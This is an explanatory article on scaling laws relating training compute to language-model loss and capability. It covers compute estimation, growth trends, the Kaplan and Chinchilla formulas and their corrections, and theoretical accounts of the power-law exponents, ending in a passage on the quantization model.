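# Mathematical models of training compute and AI capability

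## Compute, capability and the curves that can join them

Mathematical models of training compute and AI capability are formulas that relate how much computation is used to train an AI system to how well the system performs. Researchers fit them to existing systems, developers use them to plan training runs, and forecasters extend them to estimate what future systems will be able to do. The formulas also bear on a dispute over whether improvement compounds when each generation of AI systems helps to build the next.

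### Training and its cost

Most of the formulas concern language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Researchers usually measure the results of pre-training by the loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen.

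A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into a model. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

A simple count gives the total. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Correcting the parameters costs about twice as much, because the program has to carry the error back through the layers and also work out an adjustment for each parameter. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is

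C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They left out the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. They also left out the part of the computation that grows with the length of text in view, but this part is small for large models processing passages of moderate length. If training goes over the same data more than once, D includes the tokens from every pass.

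Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists.

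In "mixture-of-experts" models, which route each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N should count only the parameters used for each token. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 13 billion per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 400 billion parameters into the formula would give a figure about thirty times too high. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a similar ratio, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, so a model's advertised size is now a poor guide to its training compute.

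Developers often do not publish N and D. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, describes a second method, based on hardware, in *Estimation*, a guide to how it fills its public database of AI models. The method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia chips with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, which comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30 percent utilisation.

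Epoch AI gives its well-documented estimates of training compute a margin of error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its speculative ones, including the one for GPT-4, a factor of 31. It also has a third method, used for models about which almost nothing is public, which is to infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates when studying how scores depend on compute, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

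### A chain of separate relations

Linking FLOP to the pace of AI research takes a chain of formulas. More training compute lowers the loss, and a model with a lower loss tends to score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Researchers estimate a model's general capability from its scores on many benchmarks or from the length of task it can complete. That capability determines how much useful research the model can do. The research then improves the methods and tools for training the next generation, so the chain forms a loop.

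Each link in the chain has its own curve and its own evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some links than for others. A tight fit between compute and loss is not evidence about the link between capability and research output. The curve for the whole chain may also differ in shape from the curve for any one link. For example, a smooth, slow fall in loss can produce an S-shaped rise in a test score.

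### Four candidate curves

Four types of curve recur in this literature. In a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In a log-linear relation, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. A sigmoid starts flat, rises and levels off at a ceiling. In an exponential relation, adding a fixed amount of compute multiplies the output by a fixed factor, which is a much stronger claim than any of the other three.

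The table below uses invented numbers. All four curves start at 10 with one unit of compute and reach 20 when compute rises tenfold.

| Curve | Rule in this example | Compute 1 | Compute 10 | Compute 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, y = a·x^b | each tenfold rise doubles y | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Log-linear, y = a + b·log x | each tenfold rise adds 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sigmoid in log x, ceiling 100 | each tenfold rise multiplies the odds y/(100 − y) by 2.25 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
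| Exponential, y = a·e^(bx) | every 9 further units of compute double y | 10 | 20 | 20,480 |

The exponential curve is easy to distinguish from the start. The other three are still close together after a hundredfold rise in compute, and with noisy data an analyst could easily pick the wrong one. After a ten-thousandfold rise, the power law reaches 160, the sigmoid 74 and the log-linear curve 50.

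Power laws, sigmoids, log-linear relations and exponentials all have uses. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law between compute and loss. Epoch AI fits sigmoids to benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Log-linear relations suit capability scales that have no ceiling. The clearest use of an exponential concerns running a finished model rather than training it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that if each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially with the number of attempts, provided the attempts are independent and there is a way to pick out the correct one. When applied to training compute, "exponential" usually describes growth over time, not the relation between compute and capability.

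The axes change how each curve looks. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios cover equal distances, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced.

| Curve | Plain axes | Semi-log (compute axis logarithmic) | Log-log (both axes logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, b between 0 and 1 | rises ever more slowly, no ceiling | bends upward | straight line with slope b |
| Log-linear | flattens faster, no ceiling | straight line | bends downward |
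| Sigmoid in log x | creeps towards its ceiling | S-shape | nearly straight, then flat |
| Exponential | bends upward | bends upward very steeply | bends upward |

The same power law looks like a slowdown on linear axes and an acceleration on semi-log axes. On log-log axes, the lower end of a sigmoid is practically indistinguishable from a power law, so a straight line there does not rule out a ceiling further on. Charts of growth over time usually have a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

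A good fit does not justify extending the line indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues' relation held over a 100-million-fold range of compute, but Zhao advises treating any such fit as local, because a new bottleneck, such as a shortage of good data, can change the slope.

Elasticity measures the steepness of a curve without units, as the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in input. For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.050 for loss against compute, given enough data and a model of the best size for the compute budget. One percent more compute therefore lowered the loss by about 0.05 percent, and ten times as much compute multiplied it by 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89, a fall of 11 percent.

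Only a power law has the same elasticity everywhere. In the table of invented numbers, the power law's elasticity stays at 0.30, while the log-linear curve's falls from 0.43 to 0.14 after the hundredfold rise. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so a single low one can make the overall elasticity low. If a one percent gain in compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, and a one percent gain in capability raises research output by 0.2 percent, then the elasticity of research output with respect to compute is only 0.1.

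### How fast training compute has grown

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen roughly 10,000 times in all. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5.0 × 10^26. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was similar, at about 4.2 times a year. Grok 4 is the largest run with a public estimate in these data, but larger runs may exist.

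The growth rate depends on which models one counts. In an earlier analysis of the years from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for all notable models and 5.3 for those among the ten largest at their release. For language models the factor was 9.5 from mid-2017, largely because they started small. After they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, around 2020, growth for the largest language models slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. Growth for the largest models of all kinds also slowed around 2018, to 4.2, or to 3.3 if one includes two game-playing systems that used unusual amounts of compute. A range of 4 to 5 covers most of these results.

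*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gets a lower figure, 3.5 times a year, by fitting a line through twelve selected models from 2012 to 2026. But twelve models is a small sample, and the first and last alone imply about 4.7 times a year. Epoch AI's larger samples deserve more weight.

To test whether growth in training compute is speeding up, Epoch AI compared a plain exponential with a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It refitted both curves to a thousand random resamplings of the data. For the largest models, the hyperbolic curve never fit better. For notable models in general, it fit better in about a quarter of the resamplings, which doesn't establish an acceleration but doesn't rule one out either.

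The growth has three sources: more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and better chips. Most of it comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has improved by only about 50% a year since 2023. Longer runs cannot contribute for much longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run no longer makes economic sense. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs can keep growing fivefold a year only while they get longer or use a rising share of the world's chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the trend would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's if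 it continued to 2030, which is far from certain.

### Exponential growth without feedback

Put the two pieces together. Let compute start at C₀ and grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is C₀·g^t, and let capability follow a power law, y = a·C^b. Then

y(t) = a·(C₀·g^t)^b = a·C₀^b·(g^b)^t

Capability grows exponentially, by a factor of g^b a year. With g = 5 and the exponent of 0.30 from the invented example, it grows by a factor of 1.62 a year and doubles about every 17 months. All of this growth comes from people buying more chips each year, and the derivation doesn't involve AI systems doing research.

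If compute grows fivefold a year, Kaplan and colleagues' power-law exponent implies that loss falls by about 8 percent each year. Under a log-linear relation, the same growth in compute raises capability by a constant amount each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This fits a log-linear relation, but training methods also changed over that period, so compute cannot account for all of the rise.

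An exponential rise in capability over time is not evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. It doesn't rule this out either, since feedback limited by diminishing returns could also produce steady exponential growth. Spending on compute does create a kind of feedback, because investors pay for larger training runs when earlier models have done well, but this feedback depends on chip production and would stop if the funding stopped. The stronger claim is that AI's own research would speed up progress even if human labour and compute were held fixed.

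Even a visible acceleration in capability would not by itself show that there is feedback. In the example above, if compute began to grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the annual growth of capability would rise from a factor of 1.62 to a factor of 2, again with no contribution from AI research. Detecting feedback requires first measuring the growth in compute and human effort, then checking whether capability has grown faster than those inputs alone would produce.

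## How prediction error falls with training compute

The link from training compute to loss has the most evidence of any link in the chain. A model's loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of 0. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent.

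### The first power laws

Power laws for the errors of neural networks are older than large language models. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2022 workshop paper, trace them to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1994 on how test error falls with more training data. Kaplan and colleagues turned them into a planning tool for language models in 2020. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found one power law for each resource, which holds when the other resources are plentiful:

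L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N and D are again parameters and tokens, and C is in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss barely changed. This is why later formulas could leave out almost everything except N and D.

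Researchers also used the same experiments to estimate how best to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger and trained on 1.9 times as much text. Developers built very large models on modest amounts of data. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher have between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

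In these formulas the loss keeps falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the actual loss must level off above zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but they saw no flattening in the range they tested.

### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

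L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have on this text.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens.
- A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one shrinks.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the penalties are added together, increasing one resource does not remove the penalty for a lack of the other. An infinitely large model trained on D tokens would still have a loss of E + B/D^β. The excess loss is the part above E, which more compute can remove.

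### The best split of a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who picks N has also picked D = C/(6N). The excess loss then depends on N alone:

L − E = A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the size penalty and raises the data penalty. The best N is where the slope is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying by N gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In words, one percent more parameters would now save exactly as much loss as one percent fewer tokens would add. Putting C/(6N) back in for D and solving for N gives the best size and the best amount of data:

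N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). At this optimum the data penalty is always α/β times the size penalty, so the whole excess loss is (1 + α/β)·A/N*^α. Since N* grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the excess loss obeys a power law in compute:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. The compute exponent γ is therefore smaller than either α or β, because extra compute must go toward both a larger model and more data.

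With the unrounded constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, γ is 0.155. Ten times as much compute reduces the excess loss by about 30 percent, since 10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70. Halving the excess loss takes 88 times as much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split in two ways that don't need the formula. First, they trained each model size for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size that minimized the loss. The best size grew as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the formula, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's estimate was C^0.73.

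To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size (70 billion parameters), on more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. On the tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for Gopher. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but the difference was large, and researchers now usually call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

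### The corrected constants

The formula gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget, with about 59 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the cause of this mismatch in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula, leaving out five runs with very few tokens per parameter.

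Two mistakes explained most of the mismatch. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and D is so large that this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also made the error bars far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, but that precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

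The table applies both sets of constants to Gopher's budget.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| Best model size | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| Exponent γ of the excess loss | 0.155 | 0.178 |
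| Excess loss | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| Excess loss with ten times the compute | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Share of the excess removed | 30% | 34% |
| Rise in compute that halves the excess | 88 times | 49 times |

The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula implies the excess loss halves about every 2.4 years. But the excess is now a small part of the total, so with ten times Gopher's compute, the total loss falls only from 1.97 to 1.92, or 2.7 percent, whereas Kaplan's exponent gives a drop of 11 percent.

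Loss changes little near the optimal split between model size and data. Halving the model and doubling the data there raises the excess loss by only 3 percent. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore train a smaller model for longer, with little increase in loss, and use less compute each time the model runs. Larger departures from the optimum waste much more compute. By the corrected formula, a well-split run could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The exact optimum is also hard to locate because loss varies so little around it. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

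### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between C^0.73 and C^0.50 to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's set-up, then corrected one thing at a time and remeasured the exponent for the best model size each time.

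| Change, each added to the ones above unless noted | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune learning rate, batch size and optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

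Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. It accounts for most of the computation in a tiny model but little in a large one, so leaving it out understates the compute that small models use. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, though the smallest models would have done best with fewer tokens than that in total. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate schedule, but it made little difference.

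Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion, mostly by calculation. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), they started from Hoffmann's formula, recalculated everything without the embedding parameters (the ones that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers), and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. The simulated exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do, but both explanations involve distortions that are severe in small models and shrink as models grow.

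The missing floor explains much of the other disagreement, over how fast the loss itself falls. If the excess loss follows a power law with exponent γ, the total loss L has a local exponent of γ·(L − E)/L, where E is the floor. With the corrected constants, this is 0.049 at a loss of 2.5, close to Kaplan's 0.050, though the match is partly luck because the two teams used different text. At Gopher's budget, it falls to 0.014. On this reading, Kaplan's law described the range it was fitted to well, but it did not capture how the curve flattens beyond that range.

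### When text runs out

Hoffmann's models were trained for less than one pass over their data. When developers run short of new text, they train on the old text again. The formula can't represent this because D stands for both the amount of text available and the amount of training done on it. From here on, let D be the number of tokens in the dataset and T the number processed in training, including repeats.

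Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a repair in 2023: replace D in the formula with an effective amount of data. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, restate it in a form equivalent to

D_eff = D + D·r·(1 − e^(−R/r))

where R = T/D − 1 is the number of extra passes and r is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. Later ones add less and less, and the effective amount never exceeds (1 + r) times D.

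This formula still can't describe overfitting, in which a model too large for its data memorises it and gets worse on new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built a form that can:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The three terms in h are penalties for a model that is too small, for too little training, and for a model that is too large for its data. The γ here is a fitted constant unrelated to the exponent for compute. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h, and with plentiful data and a single pass the formula reduces to Hoffmann's. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀, whereas in Hoffmann's formula it grows without limit. With a fixed amount of text, increasing the model beyond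 a certain size raises the loss, even with unlimited training.

Bryant and Liu tested their form on nine sets of training runs, five of them from published work on language models. They fitted each formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the tenth or so that used the most, then did the same for the runs with the most data. Their form had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table gives some of the errors for the runs that used the most compute. An error of 0.01 means that predictions were typically off by about one percent of the loss.

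| Training runs | Hoffmann's form | Muennighoff's form | Bryant and Liu's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's own | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Muennighoff's, with repeated text | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Farseer, a large open set | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| TinyStories, small models on children's stories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 |

The form fails on TinyStories, one of the data-limited settings it was meant for. On the published language-model runs, however, the gain is large and consistent, even without repeated data.

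The form also shows how the best plan changes with the price of data. Bryant and Liu give an example with a fixed total budget and partly invented constants. If data is free, the best plan is to train a model of 5.2 billion parameters for a single pass over 320 billion tokens. If one new example costs as much as 10^13 FLOP, which is roughly the case for expert labels, the best plan is to train a model of 210 million parameters for about 1,250 passes over 860 million tokens.

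### Curves that change slope

In all these formulas, error falls smoothly as compute rises, as long as developers keep model size and data in balance. Some measured curves are less regular. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results at high compute, which suggested that the best large models might be even smaller than their formula implies, but they left the bend out of the formula. Other curves bend sharply, or show error rising before it falls.

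To describe such curves, Caballero and colleagues borrowed the smoothly broken power law from astrophysics in their 2022 paper. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data, y is the error, and a is the floor. The exponent is c₀ when x is well below d, where the large bracket is close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ when x is well above d. The constant f sets how gradual this change is. If c₁ is negative enough, the error rises after the break. Each additional break adds another bracket.

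Such a curve can fit almost any data, so it should be judged by how well it predicts new results. In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only by including runs with at least 720 examples, past this break in the curve. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from right up to the break. Measurements taken well before a change of slope can't be used to predict it with any formula in this section.

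The 2026 paper on unified scaling laws extends the idea to several inputs at once: parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Its outer structure is

y = a₀ + 1/(1/(Q₁ + 1/(Q₂ + 1/a₁)) + 1/a₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are sums of broken power laws in all the inputs, a₀ is the floor, and a₂ is the ceiling. As Q₂ shrinks, the fraction containing it grows, which is how the formula represents overfitting.

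Caballero and colleagues compared the unified law with Hoffmann's form, Muennighoff's form and three simplified versions of the law itself. The unified law made the best predictions beyond the fitted range on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Its error was 0.4 percent on Hoffmann's runs, compared with 1.7 percent for Hoffmann's form, and 0.8 percent on Muennighoff's repeated-data runs, compared with 6.2 percent for Muennighoff's form. However, nine language tasks is a small sample, and the closest competitors were the law's own simplified versions. Bryant and Liu did not include the unified law in their comparison, and the two papers held out different runs, so their error figures don't show which form is better. Both papers do show that there are now more accurate formulas than Hoffmann's, even on Hoffmann's data.

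### How far the exponents depend on the fit

If several formulas fit the same training runs, the exponents may depend on the chosen formula and fitting method as much as on how models learn. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that differences in formula, training set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

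The evidence above supports the objection. In Porian's experiments the exponent for model size dropped from 0.84 to 0.50, yet all five fits were almost perfectly straight lines on log-log axes, with an R² of at least 0.99 (1 would be perfect), so the quality of the fit did not reveal a wrong exponent. *Skaling* (2026) similarly compares Hoffmann's formula with one in which model size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's work. On the full Farseer runs the two have R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, but Hoffmann's formula has three times the error when predicting larger models.

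A few unusual runs can also change the fitted constants. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five omitted runs, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and E from 1.82 to 1.89.

The floor, or irreducible loss, is the least reliable part of the formula. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula several times to independent samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. This can reverse a practical conclusion, as it did when the team compared two designs for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Which design looked better in the long run depended on whether they gave both the same floor or let each have its own.

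At today's scale, the uncertainty in E is comparable to the excess loss itself. By the corrected constants, a model trained on text like Hoffmann's with Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have an excess loss of about 0.05. The standard error of E is 0.03, and those five extra runs alone move E by 0.07. The formula therefore can't show how much removable loss such a model has left, and any claim that pre-training is close to its floor, or far from it, needs other evidence.

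The compute exponent γ is more stable than the constants it is calculated from, at least for one dataset. Hoffmann's original constants, the corrected ones and the fit with the five extra runs give γ values of 0.155, 0.178 and 0.196. With these values, ten times the compute removes between 30 and 36 percent of the excess error. The result that model size and data should grow equally also held after every correction. The exponents are best read as properties of a particular dataset, type of model and training method, and a developer has to measure them again when any of these changes. Theories of why the error follows a power law don't depend on the exact values.

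### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers need the formulas mainly to forecast a training run they can afford only once. Chinchilla was an early success. Its size and amount of training data were extrapolated from experiments with models of at most about 16 billion parameters.

A newer method predicts the whole course of training. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, relies on the fact that loss curves from models of different sizes can coincide after one subtracts a common offset and rescales each curve by its final loss and its length. This requires every run to have the same number of tokens per parameter and a learning rate adjusted to the length of the run. To predict a larger run, one takes the shape of the curve from the small runs and the final loss from an ordinary scaling law. Bu, Han and colleagues used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion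 parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent throughout the predicted curve. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the 7-billion-parameter model used only about three times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

Lourie and colleagues extrapolated further, from at most 34 million parameters to 268 million, or about 60 times the compute. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law appeared but predicted poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. Scaling laws can therefore seem to fail in small models only because the models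 were poorly tuned. How the researchers counted parameters made little difference to the predicted loss, although it had mattered a great deal for Kaplan's split.

Exponents fitted in one study don't carry over to another. Bu and colleagues got a compute exponent of 0.091 in one of their fits, about half the corrected Chinchilla value. At that rate, ten times the compute would remove only 19 percent of the excess error above the floor. Their models and data were different, and the fit itself may account for part of the gap, because a lower estimate of the floor comes with a smaller exponent.

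Even a half-percent error in the predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, roughly 40 percent more or less at Gopher's budget by the corrected formula. A forecast that accurate is good enough to show that a large run has gone wrong, but it can miss the effect of a modest improvement in training methods.

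## Why the error follows a power law

The fitted formulas describe how fast the loss falls, but they don't explain why it follows a power law or show whether it will continue to. Theorists have traced the exponent to the complexity of the data, to how often different skills are needed to predict text, and to the geometry of the network. These explanations all concern the excess loss, the part above the floor, and each predicts an exponent that experiments can check.

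### Approximating a smooth function

A network turns each input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these lists lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible lists. Similarly, the points of a crumpled sheet of paper sit in three-dimensional space but need only two coordinates. Researchers call this surface the data manifold and its number of coordinates, d, the intrinsic dimension. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat training as approximating a smooth function on this surface. Suppose the network cuts the surface into small cubes with sides of length s and fits a linear function inside each one.

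- Covering the surface takes about s^(−d) cubes. Each cube uses up some parameters, so N ∝ s^(−d).
- A straight-line function misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
- The excess loss grows with the square of the miss, so it is proportional to s⁴.

Putting these together gives

L − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent for model size is therefore α = 4/d. Halving s cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many for d = 4 and about a trillion times as many for d = 40.

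*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. With D training examples spread over the surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data is also 4/d.

The theory works well where researchers can control d. Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between the students' internal activations and found that 4/α was close to d. When they raised the error to a power p instead of squaring it, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as predicted. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, also fit the theory, but Bahri and colleagues found the relation less clear on real images.

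The theory fits language models poorly. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. The theory allows for this, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent when the function has some simple structure that the network can exploit. However, Kaplan's exponent comes from a formula without a floor, and the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.35 implies d ≈ 11, which is much further from the measured value. So the theory gives only a loose bound for language and can't predict the exponent.

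### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a single fact or a method for adding numbers. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used pieces first. They also suppose that the frequencies of use follow a power law, as word frequencies do (Zipf's law).

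Let the k-th most common skill have frequency p_k = k^(−(1+a))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose each prediction depends on exactly one skill and costs one unit of excess loss if the model lacks it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the excess loss is the sum of the frequencies that remain:

L − E = p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^(−a)/(a·Z)

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. For a = 0.5, Z is 2.612, so the most common skill accounts for 38 percent of predictions, the second most common for 14 percent and the hundredth for 0.04 percent.

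| Skills learned | Excess loss remaining | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.005% |

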